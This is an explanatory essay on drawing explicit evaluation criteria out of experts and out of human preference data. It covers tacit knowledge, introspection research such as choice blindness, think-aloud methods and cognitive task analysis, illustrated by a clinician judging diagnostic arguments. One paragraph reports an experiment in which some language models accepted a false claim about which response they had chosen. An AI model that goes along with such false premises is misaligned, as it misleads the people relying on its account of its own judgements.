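# Extracting explicit evaluation criteria from experts and from human preference data

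## What does it mean to make a judgement's criteria explicit?

Making a judgement's criteria explicit means writing down the qualities a person uses to judge one piece of work better than another. Organisations have long wanted such lists, mostly so that newcomers can learn from experts and the expertise stays when an expert leaves. Developers of language models now want them too, because they train and rank their models on large collections of human choices between two answers, with no reasons recorded. There are broadly two ways to get a list: either interview and observe the judge, or work out from the judge's past verdicts which qualities would account for them.

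In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman becomes breathless ten days after a knee replacement and feels a sharp pain in her chest when she breathes in. Two trainee doctors each write a page arguing that she has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung. A scan shows that both are right, but a senior clinician who reads the two pages approves of only the first.

The first trainee weighed the embolism against a heart attack and pneumonia and gave a finding against each of those alternatives. The trainee also acknowledged a slightly raised temperature, which pneumonia would explain better than an embolism, and ended the page by stating what the scan would have to show for the diagnosis to be wrong. The second trainee remembered a similar patient from the month before, took breathlessness after surgery to mean a clot, and treated a clear chest X-ray as proof. A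 clear X-ray counts against pneumonia, but it doesn't prove there is a clot, because many other causes of breathlessness also leave the X-ray clear.

Both diagnoses are correct and would get full marks against an answer key, but the clinician prefers the first page for its method. The second trainee's reasoning would have led to the same diagnosis for the next breathless surgical patient, even if that patient were having a heart attack.

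A careful argument can also sometimes lead to the wrong diagnosis because the patient is unusual, and a clinician may still think well of the reasoning. If she knows the scan results while she reads the arguments, and some of them reach the wrong diagnosis, her verdicts will probably mix approval of the reasoning with approval of the diagnosis, and so will any list of criteria drawn from them.

### Knowledge that nobody has stated, and knowledge that nobody can

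If asked why she prefers the first page, the clinician may say only that it is better reasoned. That is true, but the second trainee can't learn from it what to change. The clinician has made a tacit judgement, which is one that a person can make reliably without being able to state the grounds for it.

The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) that we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot tell how we do it. He thought that much of medical training worked the same way. Students struggle for weeks to see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung, and neither they nor their teachers can put what they finally learn into words. He also drew on an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones.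 People soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables, but could not identify those syllables when questioned.

Knowledge that people "cannot tell" might be knowledge that nobody has put into words yet or that nobody ever could. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins separates these cases by dividing tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid only because someone is keeping it secret or hasn't realized that another person needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, Collins holds that people could in principle spell out both of these. Collective tacit knowledge depends on sharing in the life of a group, and he thinks nobody can spell it out "as far as we can foresee", a phrase he chose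 to avoid ruling out a later discovery.

The clinician probably has some relational knowledge that she could state as soon as someone asked a good question. For example, the result of a common blood test for clots is usually raised after surgery anyway, so it proves little then. She may never have mentioned this because everyone senior on her ward knows it. Her sense of how much doubt an argument may leave open before a doctor acts on it would be harder to put into words. Collins's own example is a master baker. He argues that machines can do much of the baker's work but cannot judge how far the finished product may fall short and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to the community. Evaluating work consists largely of such judgements. If Collins is right, we should expect to get some of the clinician's criteria easily and get stuck on others, leaving undefined words like "adequate"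 in the list.

### From a verdict to a list

A criterion is one written statement of a quality that counts for or against the thing judged. "The argument names the most dangerous alternative diagnosis and gives a finding against it" is a criterion, but "better reasoned" hardly counts as one. A rubric is a set of criteria with scales or weights, used to score work. It might give up to two points for the alternative diagnosis and one for admitting a finding that does not fit. Most rubrics assume that the scorer simply adds up the weighted points. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) object in *ExecRubrics* that such a sum has limited room for penalties and overriding conditions. The clinician may well have an overriding condition, such as failing any argument that would delay urgent treatment, however many points it earns elsewhere.

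A rubric scores one piece of work at a time. Much of the data on human judgement of language models instead consists of pairwise preferences, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt a judge preferred. Here the prompt would be the patient's notes with the question of what is wrong with her, and the two responses would be the trainees' pages. A principle is a criterion worded as an instruction for choosing between two responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "select the more polite output". A constitution is a short list of principles meant to explain or guide a set of preferences. The word comes from Constitutional AI, a training method in which developers write the principles first and a language model gives feedback according to them. Findeis and colleagues instead start from the preferences and look for the principles.

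Asking the judge takes some of the judge's time and a modest number of concrete cases. It produces statements in the judge's own vocabulary, often with exceptions attached. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which interviewers show AI-written texts to senior practitioners and ask about the cues and comparisons behind each verdict. A small group then drafts written standards, and other experts apply them. Asking is limited by what people can report, and psychologists have good evidence that people misreport their reasons.

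Inferring criteria from choices starts with a collection of recorded verdicts and the things judged, and produces either numerical weights on measurable qualities or a list of principles in ordinary language. The judge does not have to be present. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) compare the two routes directly in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, with mathematics tutors as the experts. Inference is difficult because preference data records decisions but not the rationales behind them, as Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. The clinician's one choice does not show whether she likes arguments that weigh alternatives or just arguments that mention the patient's temperature, since any difference between the two pages could explain it. Narrowing this down takes many pairs that differ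 in many ways.

### What one may want from the list

Someone who asks for the clinician's criteria may want to predict which arguments she will approve of next, to learn her real reasons, or to give other people criteria they can apply. These aims are easy to confuse, and a list of criteria can meet one without meeting another.

A rule can predict what people do without their using it, as Polanyi's bicycle example shows. A rider who tips by an angle *a* at speed *v* has to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to *v*²/*a*. This formula predicts what a successful rider does, but riders do not consult it, and Polanyi adds that no one can learn to balance by studying it. Collins remarked that a robot with fast enough reactions might ride by the formula, which would make this part of cycling "not quite so tacit after all". The critique *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that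 a robot's success changes nothing about how a human rider knows what to do. The objection seems right, and it applies to extracted criteria too. A list of criteria that reproduces a clinician's verdicts describes the task she performs, but showing that it also describes her reasons takes separate evidence.

Prediction is the easiest aim to measure. Suppose the clinician has compared 200 pairs of arguments. Researchers extract a list of principles from 100 of the pairs, then use it to predict which argument she picked in each of the other 100. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of these held-out preferences that they can predict correctly from the extracted criteria, so 78 correct predictions would give 78%. The test pairs must be held out, meaning not used to make the list, because a list could score well on the pairs it came from by fitting accidents in them. Random guessing would score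 about 50%, and 100% is not a fair target if the clinician would reverse a few of her own verdicts on a second reading.

Findeis and colleagues define the problem as finding, among all constitutions of at most *n* principles, the one under which a language model's choices agree most often with the recorded choices. The length limit and the use of ordinary language keep the result readable, but the formula does not measure whether a principle was the judge's actual reason. The researchers acknowledge that the result is a "lossy" and non-unique compression of the data. Clifford and colleagues likewise report that different ways of finding principles can give constitutions that reconstruct the choices equally well but differ substantially in content. Accuracy cannot show which of these constitutions contains the judge's reasons.

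Suppose that inferring the clinician's criteria from her choices produced the principle "select the response with more expressions of doubt, such as 'may' and 'less likely'". It could predict her choices rather well, because trainees who weigh alternatives also tend to hedge, and anyone could apply it by counting words. But it isn't the criterion she uses, and a page padded with "may" would not persuade her. If trainees saw the list of principles and began to hedge everything, this one would stop predicting her verdicts.

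Suppose an expert is asked how she chooses between responses, and after some thought she says "select the response whose confidence fits the evidence". This may be her actual reason. A colleague could apply it and might make the same choices she does. A first-year student could do little with it, because judging whether confidence fits the evidence is the skill the student still has to learn. Polanyi held that explicit knowledge always has to be tacitly understood and applied, and he illustrated this with someone who learns a driving manual by heart and then sits down at the wheel for the first time. A claim that others can apply a list of criteria should therefore specify which others, and it should be tested, for instance by measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how often two judges reach the same verdict on the same item.

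She might also say that a good argument presents the history, the examination and the tests in that order. She teaches this rule and believes it, and a student can check in a minute whether an argument follows it. But if both trainees followed this order, the rule can't explain why she turned one of them down.

Which failure matters depends on how the criteria will be used. An examiner who has to explain a fail to the candidate needs the real reasons for the judgement, while someone building an automatic marker can manage without them for a while.

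### Which judgements deserve codifying

A list of criteria could meet all of these aims and still faithfully preserve bad judgement. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) is the usual starting point on this problem. It was written by two psychologists from opposed camps, Daniel Kahneman, who had long studied the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who had studied how fire commanders make good decisions under pressure. They argue that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, with stable links between identifiable cues and later outcomes, and a judge who has had the chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. An infant about to fall gravely ill very likely shows early signs, and an experienced nurse has seen enough sick infants to recognise them. A share's future price is unlikely to have any such public sign, because the current price would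 already reflect it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say there has been a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. This apparent success must have made him very confident. Even without misleading feedback, confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it often depends on how coherent the information is rather than how good it is. To judge whether an expert's judgement is worth copying, one must therefore examine the task and the expert's history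 with it.

Expert judgement has to be assessed by task, not by profession. Kahneman and Klein rate medicine as an environment of "fairly high validity", yet a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau lists physicians both among the professions where experts perform well and among those where they perform poorly. Physicians do some parts of their work well and others badly. The review lists court judges and intelligence analysts only among the poor performers. This seems at odds with Goldfarb and colleagues, who count legal reasoning and intelligence analysis among the domains where important tasks "may meet these conditions". They could be right about particular tasks, but a paper presenting its own method for codifying expert judgement ought to show which ones.

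The clinician's case also involves two tasks. Diagnosing an embolism fits the conditions well, because the signs are informative and a scan can settle the matter quickly. Approving of an argument gets much less feedback. The scan confirmed both trainees' diagnoses, so it could not show her whether she was right to prefer the first trainee's reasoning. She could learn that only by seeing how each way of reasoning fares over many later patients. Before she codifies her criteria, it would be worth checking whether the trainees she approves of go on to diagnose better than the ones she turns down. If they do not, the list may record little more than local convention.

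Many pairwise preferences can't be checked against a later event. A person who prefers one chatbot's draft of a condolence letter to another's is not predicting anything, so the two conditions hardly apply. Extracting criteria from such choices can still help people see what a model trained on the choices would learn, and perhaps reject some of those criteria. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which annotators sometimes favoured assertive or grammatically correct answers over truthful ones, and they propose using extracted principles to find such habits in a dataset.

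## Can people report what they judge by?

People are often wrong about what led them to a choice, and they rarely seem aware that they are guessing. Psychologists have tested this since at least the 1930s, usually by planting an influence on someone's choice and then asking the person what led to it. If we asked the clinician why she preferred the first trainee's page, she would almost certainly give an answer, and probably a sensible one, but it might not be what she judged by. It is less clear how far this applies to experts who judge real differences in their own field, and whether some ways of asking avoid the problem.

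### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, made the best-known case against relying on people's stated reasons. In one of their studies, interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed 52 passers-by a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, asked which was the best quality, and then asked why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

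Because the stockings were identical, people had no difference in quality to report. Other experiments in the review don't have this problem. In one from 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fix a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and casually put a cord in motion, and they typically found that solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and denied that the swinging cord had.

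People also name influences that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a selection from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the selection, yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it added to the impact. The clinician who says she values a fixed order of history, examination and tests could be making the same mistake.

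The most worrying result for anyone collecting criteria is that people can mistake the effects of their overall opinion for its causes. In *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), students watched one of two filmed interviews with the same college teacher, who was friendly in one and cold in the other. His looks, mannerisms and foreign accent were essentially the same in both, but most students who saw the friendly version found them appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said these traits had lowered their opinion of him, but in fact their opinion of him had lowered their ratings of the traits. A clinician who likes a page overall may likewise find its prose clear and its structure tidy because of that, and then list both as reasons for liking it.

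Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by considering what would plausibly make a person react that way. Their best evidence is that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment made much the same claims about what would matter as the participants did, including the same mistakes. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the clinician's stated reasons may be just what any colleague would say about good diagnostic arguments.

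This theory also implies that people will correctly report what influenced their judgment when the influence is conspicuous and plausible. The second trainee's page never considers a heart attack, which is a conspicuous and plausible reason to reject it. The clinician could name that reason correctly even if she inferred it from a general theory of good arguments rather than observing her own mind. Someone writing a rubric may not care how she identified it.

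The experiments have limits, several of which the two psychologists acknowledge. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A real influence may have been only one of several causes, so some of the other reasons people gave could also have been true. The studies also don't rule out that people might sometimes report accurately, for example if interrupted in the middle of a judgement.

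Critics added that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of a related experiment by Nisbett and a colleague found clear evidence that participants had some access to their reasons. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptical readings of the stocking study mistake what introspection is about. This could mean that a shopper who says the right-hand pair felt softer is truthfully reporting how it felt to her, and is wrong only about why it felt that way. Even so, "softer" would be a bad criterion to write down, because it would stop predicting her choice once someone rearranged the stockings.

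### Giving reasons for a choice one did not make

The four-to-one preference shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers it influenced. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and, on some trials, asked why they had chosen it. For three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected instead.

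Participants noticed the switch at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure rose to no more than 26% when every kind of detection was counted, including what people said in an interview afterwards. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more often, but the similarity of the two faces made no difference overall. The researchers called the failure to notice a switch "choice blindness". Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present this research as continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say many researchers had cited but none had carried on.

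Most participants then explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which trials involved a switch found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some participants mentioned a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving an invented reason. Other participants praised a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so they were still describing the face they had chosen.

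Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switched photographs but were too polite to say so. The same group also found the effect with jam and tea. When they secretly switched samples, people detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even between flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

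The experiment shows that a confident, detailed explanation is no evidence that the person is remembering anything. It doesn't show that all reasons are confabulated, which Johansson and colleagues mention as a "radical reading" of their results. People may well give their original reason when they remember it, and otherwise infer one from the picture in front of them.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tests this question on preference data for language models. Wu paid 50 online workers to compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses each. For half of the pairs, Wu then showed them the response they had supposedly chosen and asked them to justify the choice. In four of these ten cases, the response shown was the one they had rejected. The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One worker had chosen an explanation of Lucifer's title "morning star"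 that referred to the planet Venus. When shown the rejected response, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

Wu also had the justifications sorted by which response they described. Of the 200, 69 described something in the response the worker had really chosen, 42 described something in the swapped one, and 71 were so vague ("Good response. I like it") that they fitted either. So when workers missed a swap and gave a specific reason, it more often described their real choice than the false one. This makes stated reasons look more reliable than the 9% does, but it is still weak evidence about criteria, because remembering a feature of the chosen response doesn't show that the feature decided the choice. The vague justifications, more than a third of the total, would be useless for extracting criteria even if they were sincere.

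Two details of the design probably made swaps easy to miss. The workers saw only one response while justifying their choice, whereas professional annotation platforms often keep both in view. They were also judging unfamiliar text and may have had no strong opinion about it. Their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Wu notes that people detect more swaps, between 33% and 50%, when the experiment concerns their own moral and political attitudes.

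*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many annotators have no real preference to report. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual method of training a language model on human preferences. In the paper's data, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If an annotator picked a response more or less at random, no interview will recover a criterion behind the pick. A senior clinician reading trainees' arguments is in a much better position, since she cares about the answer and has read hundreds of them. But these experiments tested shoppers, students and online workers, so we can only guess how much better she would do.

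Replacing the annotators with language models doesn't obviously help. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen the response they had in fact rejected. Nine corrected this nearly every time, but they could look back at the reasoning they had written. When the models had given only a choice, with no reasoning, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

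### Ericsson and Simon's theory of what people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that most of the failures in Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review came from asking people for information they had never had. They later expanded the argument into a book, *Protocol Analysis*.

In their theory, short-term memory holds the few things, perhaps four, that a person is attending to, and the person can report these directly. Some of them pass into long-term memory, where finding them again is slow and can turn up the wrong thing. Some mental steps never reach short-term memory. Recognising a familiar pattern, for example, may take a tenth of a second or less, and the person becomes aware only of the result. Someone who has to explain such a step can't remember it, so they have to infer it, much as Nisbett and Wilson described.

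Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation, according to what has to happen between having a thought and saying it:

- At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person just says it. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might mutter "315" on reaching the first intermediate product.
- At Level 2, the person has to put the thought into words, as when a doctor describes the shape of a shadow she is picturing. This takes time and effort but brings in no new information.
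- At Level 3, the person has to do further thinking before speaking. A driver who must report every hazard has to keep checking which thoughts count as hazards. Someone who must give motives or reasons has to work them out.

The first two levels may slow a person's thinking but should not change its course. The third should change it, because it directs attention to things the person would otherwise have ignored. A think-aloud protocol stays at the first two levels. It is a transcript of what a person says while doing a task, after being told to voice their thoughts but not explain them. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) later returned to this contrast between thinking aloud and explaining one's thinking.

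Suppose the clinician reads the second trainee's page aloud and mutters, "Clear X-ray, fine, but what about her heart?" That is good evidence that she was looking for mention of a heart attack at that point and hadn't found it. If an interviewer asks her the next day why she rejected the page, she may give the same reason. She may also add that the page was badly organised, which could be true even if she didn't think of it while reading.

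Timing also matters for reports given after a task. Immediately after a single short task, some of a person's thoughts are still in short-term memory. After a long series of similar tasks, the thoughts blur together, and a question such as "How did you do these tasks?" encourages people to theorise. Ericsson and Simon prefer questions about particular events. They cite a wartime study in which interviewers asked pilots returning from combat to recall a time they had felt vertigo, and then to describe what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on.

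They also warn against leading questions. If an interviewer asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", someone who never thought of X could still say yes. If someone mentions X unprompted while working, the remark is much harder to explain unless they were thinking of X.

This reply to Nisbett and Wilson explains the stockings result well, since presumably none of the shoppers was thinking about position. Ericsson and Simon also agree with them that people who explained their motives afterwards did no better than outside observers at finding the real causes. But Ericsson and Simon's theory offers no way to learn about influences that the person never attended to. If a page's length sways the clinician without her noticing, thinking aloud won't reveal it. They quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains", so her silence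 about length is no evidence that length doesn't matter.

The theory implies that experts have particular difficulty reporting what they judge by. As people practise a task, its steps become automatic and stop passing through short-term memory, so people perform them faster but can't report them. A senior clinician may therefore have the least to say about the parts of the judgement she performs best, and a colleague with five years' experience might give a fuller account.

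Ericsson and Simon describe a 1932 experiment that resembles criteria extraction on a small scale. People learned to recognise examples of an invented concept and then tried to describe it. Between 20% and 25% of the successful learners' descriptions were defective, usually because they were too broad, although those learners could almost always draw two correct examples. Ericsson and Simon suggest that the learners may never have had a complete rule, even a tacit one, because remembering examples would have been enough to do the task. If they are right, an expert asked for the rule behind her verdicts may not have one.

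In the second experiment, from the 1970s, people wrote down their rule while learning a concept, then sorted a set of test items using what they had learned. A week later they sorted the items again by following their written rules, and strangers sorted them by the same rules. The writers' second sorting agreed better with the strangers' sorting than with their own first one, so they had evidently known something in the first session that they hadn't written down. The loss was fairly small, though, and all the sorts agreed closely. Diagnostic arguments are much more complex than invented concepts, so a written rubric for judging them would probably lose more.

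### Does giving reasons change the verdict?

Ericsson and Simon's claim that thinking aloud doesn't change people's thinking can be tested by comparing people who talk while they work with people who work in silence. A 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 such studies with nearly 3,500 participants. The average correlation between thinking aloud and performance was −.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. When the instructions asked people to describe or explain their thoughts, they performed better than the silent groups. Every kind of talking tended to slow people down.

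One of the three researchers had invented the theory being tested, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. Two later studies with 201 people found that thinking aloud did not disrupt performance on a test of trick questions. An average effect near zero can still include exceptions, and some researchers have found that talking interferes with puzzles that people solve by sudden insight.

Explaining improves performance, which helps students but is a problem for anyone studying the clinician's normal judgement, because explaining makes her judge differently from usual. The studies also measured performance, which is simplest where a task has right answers. Her opinion of an argument has no right answer to check it against, so talking might shift it without anyone noticing.

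In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 college students to rate brands of strawberry jam that experts had already rated, and told some of the students to analyse why they felt the way they did. Those students agreed less with the experts. Their ratings had a correlation of about .11 with the experts' ratings, compared with .55 for the students who simply rated the jams (1 would mean complete agreement and 0 no relation). The .55 figure comes from Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis*, which takes it from a popular book.

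In the second study, 243 students chose among college courses, and Wilson and Schooler compared the choices with expert opinion. Some students analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the control group's. Wilson and Schooler think the two exercises do harm in different ways. Analysing reasons draws attention to qualities that are easy to name but not very important, and people then choose by those. Rating many attributes makes the options look more alike. A long rubric could presumably have the same effect on people who score with it.

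Agreement with experts is a debatable standard for jam, since a student who prefers a different one hasn't made an error. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that a change of attitude after thinking about reasons isn't harmful in itself and might reflect a better informed view, but they argue that it can have bad consequences. The students were also novices, who may have had few words for what makes a jam good and so used whichever came to mind. A clinician who teaches has a much larger vocabulary for arguments, so I expect her verdicts to shift less.

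Even so, it seems wise to record her verdict before asking for reasons, and to collect some verdicts before the first interview, in case the interview changes how she reads later pages.

Putting an experience into words can also damage memory for it, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Engstler-Schooler, people watched a film of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who did an unrelated task. When many laboratories repeated the experiment for a joint report in 2014, they found a smaller effect that depended on timing. The difference was 4 points when people wrote the description straight after the film and 16 points when they wrote it twenty minutes later.

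Ericsson (2002), in *Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non-verbal experience without reactivity*, interprets verbal overshadowing within the theory of verbal reports. Describing a face in detail requires much more than reporting the thoughts a person would have had anyway, so the theory would predict some interference. This is probably a greater risk when people judge X-rays or faces than when they judge written arguments, which are already in words.

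### What to ask an expert

The table applies these findings to the clinician. The ratings in the last column are rough because most of the evidence comes from non-experts.

| Question or instruction | What she has to do | Likely value of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Say whatever goes through your mind as you read." | Voice thoughts she is already having | Good evidence of what she noticed, with gaps where her reading is automatic |
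| "What were you thinking when you reached the X-ray?" (asked at once) | Recall a recent thought | Fairly good, but worse after several more pages |
| "Tell me about the last time you rejected an argument with the right diagnosis." | Recall one event | Useful detail, limited by her memory |
| "Why did you prefer this page?" | Work out a cause | Plausible, and more likely to be right if the deciding quality was conspicuous |
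| "What makes a good diagnostic argument?" | State a general theory | Good evidence of what she teaches, weak evidence of what she goes by |
| "Did it matter that the trainee considered a heart attack?" | Assess a cause someone else suggested | Weak, because it is easy to say yes |
| "Would you have liked it less without the remark about temperature?" | Predict her own reaction | Weak, but easy to check |

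An interviewer also has to accept "I don't know" as an answer. Ericsson and Simon describe a boy who had learned to predict from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked how the winning and losing patterns differed, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that contradicted the patterns he had been using successfully. A clinician who wants to be helpful could easily invent a criterion in the same way, and readers couldn't tell it from a real one.

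The less reliable questions can still produce ideas worth testing. If the clinician says that she liked the trainee's remark about the raised temperature, a researcher can prepare new arguments in two versions that differ only in whether they admit an awkward finding. Comparable clinicians who haven't heard the hypothesis then judge one version each. If the admission makes no difference to their verdicts, it probably doesn't have the effect she thinks it does, at least on clinicians like her. To learn about her own verdicts, the researcher would need to give her many such arguments, mixing the versions so that she can't tell what is being tested. The same method can detect influences that she would never mention, such as the length of a page or which of the two she reads first.

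## How do cognitive task analysis and think-aloud protocols draw out criteria?

To find an expert's criteria, interviewers ask about particular cases or record the expert at work, then write the criteria themselves from what the expert said. They rarely ask for the criteria directly. Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the cues, goals and decisions behind skilled work. *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026) dates the name to the 1970s, when machines were taking over repetitive physical work and lists of visible actions no longer described the work left to people. Reviewers have since counted more than 100 such methods.

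Researchers have mostly used these methods to teach people a task, such as commanding a fire crew or recognising a sick infant. Using them to draw out how an expert judges other people's work is slightly different. When a clinician reads trainees' arguments, the incident is a page she read, and the cues are what she noticed on it.

### The critical decision method

The critical decision method, which Gary Klein and two colleagues described in 1989, has become the best-established of these interviews. The interviewer spends up to two hours going several times over a single incident that the expert remembers.

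They begin by choosing an incident where experience made a difference, because experts handle routine cases too automatically to have much to report. Militello says that new interviewers find this step particularly hard. Suppose the clinician remembers a page she nearly approved but ended up rejecting. In it, the trainee argued that a 70-year-old man with sudden pain in his side and back had a kidney stone, and proposed a scan the next morning. The reasoning was orderly, and the diagnosis turned out to be correct.

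The interviewer then asks what happened, step by step, and writes a timeline. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) provides a script for a shortened version, which opens with "Please walk me through your most recent problem" and later invites the expert to correct the timeline. The clinician first says that she rejected the page because it missed an aneurysm, a swelling of the body's main artery that can burst and kill within hours. When she reviews the timeline, she corrects herself. She had liked the page until she reached the words "tomorrow morning", and only then turned back to look for the man's blood pressure. An interviewer who had stopped at her first account would have written a criterion about naming dangerous alternatives and missed that the delay set off her objection.

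On the next pass, the interviewer asks about the cues, goals and similar cases behind each entry in the timeline. One of Hoffman's questions is "What information did you need or use to make this judgment?" The clinician might answer, "His blood pressure was on the low side. It should be high in a man in that much pain, and the trainee wrote the number down and moved on." Asked what she was trying to find out, she might say whether the man would be safe overnight. The blood pressure is a cue, and making sure he would be safe overnight is a goal, which suggests that she judges the plan as well as the diagnosis.

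Finally, the interviewer asks how she would have judged the page if the details had been different. If the patient had been 25, she says, waiting would have been fine, because such aneurysms are very rare at that age. If the trainee had mentioned an aneurysm and still proposed to wait, she would have rejected the page anyway. These questions reveal exceptions and limits, which people seldom volunteer. Because they ask her to predict her own reactions, the interviewer should check her answers against pages she actually judges.

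Turning the remark about blood pressure into a criterion takes several decisions. "The trainee went past a low blood pressure" applies to only one page. "The argument explains abnormal findings" is more general, but it could miss the man's blood pressure, which might have been normal for someone at rest and odd only for someone in pain. A better wording is "the argument accounts for each recorded finding that would be surprising if its diagnosis were right". Most of those words are the interviewer's, so the clinician should check whether they fit other pages she has rejected.

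The evidence that this method finds people's real criteria is indirect. Militello cites a study in which people retold their incidents the same way three and five months later, and others in which separate analysts agreed on how to classify the interview material. In another, nurses who had not taken part judged the findings accurate, useful and specific. But a stable account can still be wrong, and colleagues' approval is hard to interpret because outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's studies gave the same plausible but mistaken reasons as the participants. The nursing interviews are more encouraging in that they turned up expertise missing from existing training materials. If the nurses had only been repeating a textbook theory, those materials would presumably have included it already.

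Militello also trained a team at a children's hospital to use the method on sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that is easy to miss early. The team interviewed 14 physicians, from interns to senior faculty, and collected 23 incidents. At least two analysts reviewed each incident, listed the cues the physician had described, and resolved their disagreements. One important cue was how fast blood returns to the skin after someone presses on it. Physicians assessed this in different ways, so the team listed the variants.

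The team then built simulated cases from the interviews and tried them on 18 physicians. Experts had 2.6 times the novices' odds of recognising sepsis, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the result is compatible with novices doing better. NDMA's *CTA in E/Affect* (2023), a collection of success stories from an association that promotes these methods, still calls the result "compelling evidence". Even a clear result would have shown only that the simulated cases required real skill, not that the list of cues was complete.

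### Applied cognitive task analysis

Critical decision interviews take practice to conduct well. In the 1990s the US Navy wanted methods that its own course designers could use. Militello, Hutton and colleagues developed three shorter interviews, which they described in *Applied Cognitive Task Analysis (ACTA) Methodology* (1997). Militello and Hutton presented them to a wider audience the next year in *Applied cognitive task analysis (ACTA)*.

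The task diagram takes 20 minutes or less. The interviewer asks the expert to break the task into three to six steps and say which need difficult thinking. The clinician might list reading the patient's notes, forming her own view, reading the trainee's page, checking it against the notes, and deciding whether the remaining doubt is acceptable. She would probably call the last step the hard one. The diagram keeps the interviewer from spending an hour on steps that a simple checklist could cover, though it doesn't produce any criteria itself.

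The knowledge audit collects short examples of expertise instead of one long incident. Its questions cover eight areas where earlier research found that experts differ from novices, such as recognising anomalies and knowing tricks of the trade. In Hoffman's version, the interviewer asks for "an instance where you spotted a deviation from the norm". The clinician might reply, "One page was too tidy. Every finding pointed the same way, and patients are hardly ever like that. I went back to the notes and he'd left two things out."

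The interviewer has to separate the cue that made the expert suspicious from the fault she found. Under the criterion "Mark down arguments in which all the findings agree", a trainee would lose marks even if the patient's findings really did all fit the diagnosis. "The argument reports the findings in the notes that count against its diagnosis" is a better criterion because it addresses the fault itself, and anyone with the notes and some medical training can check it.

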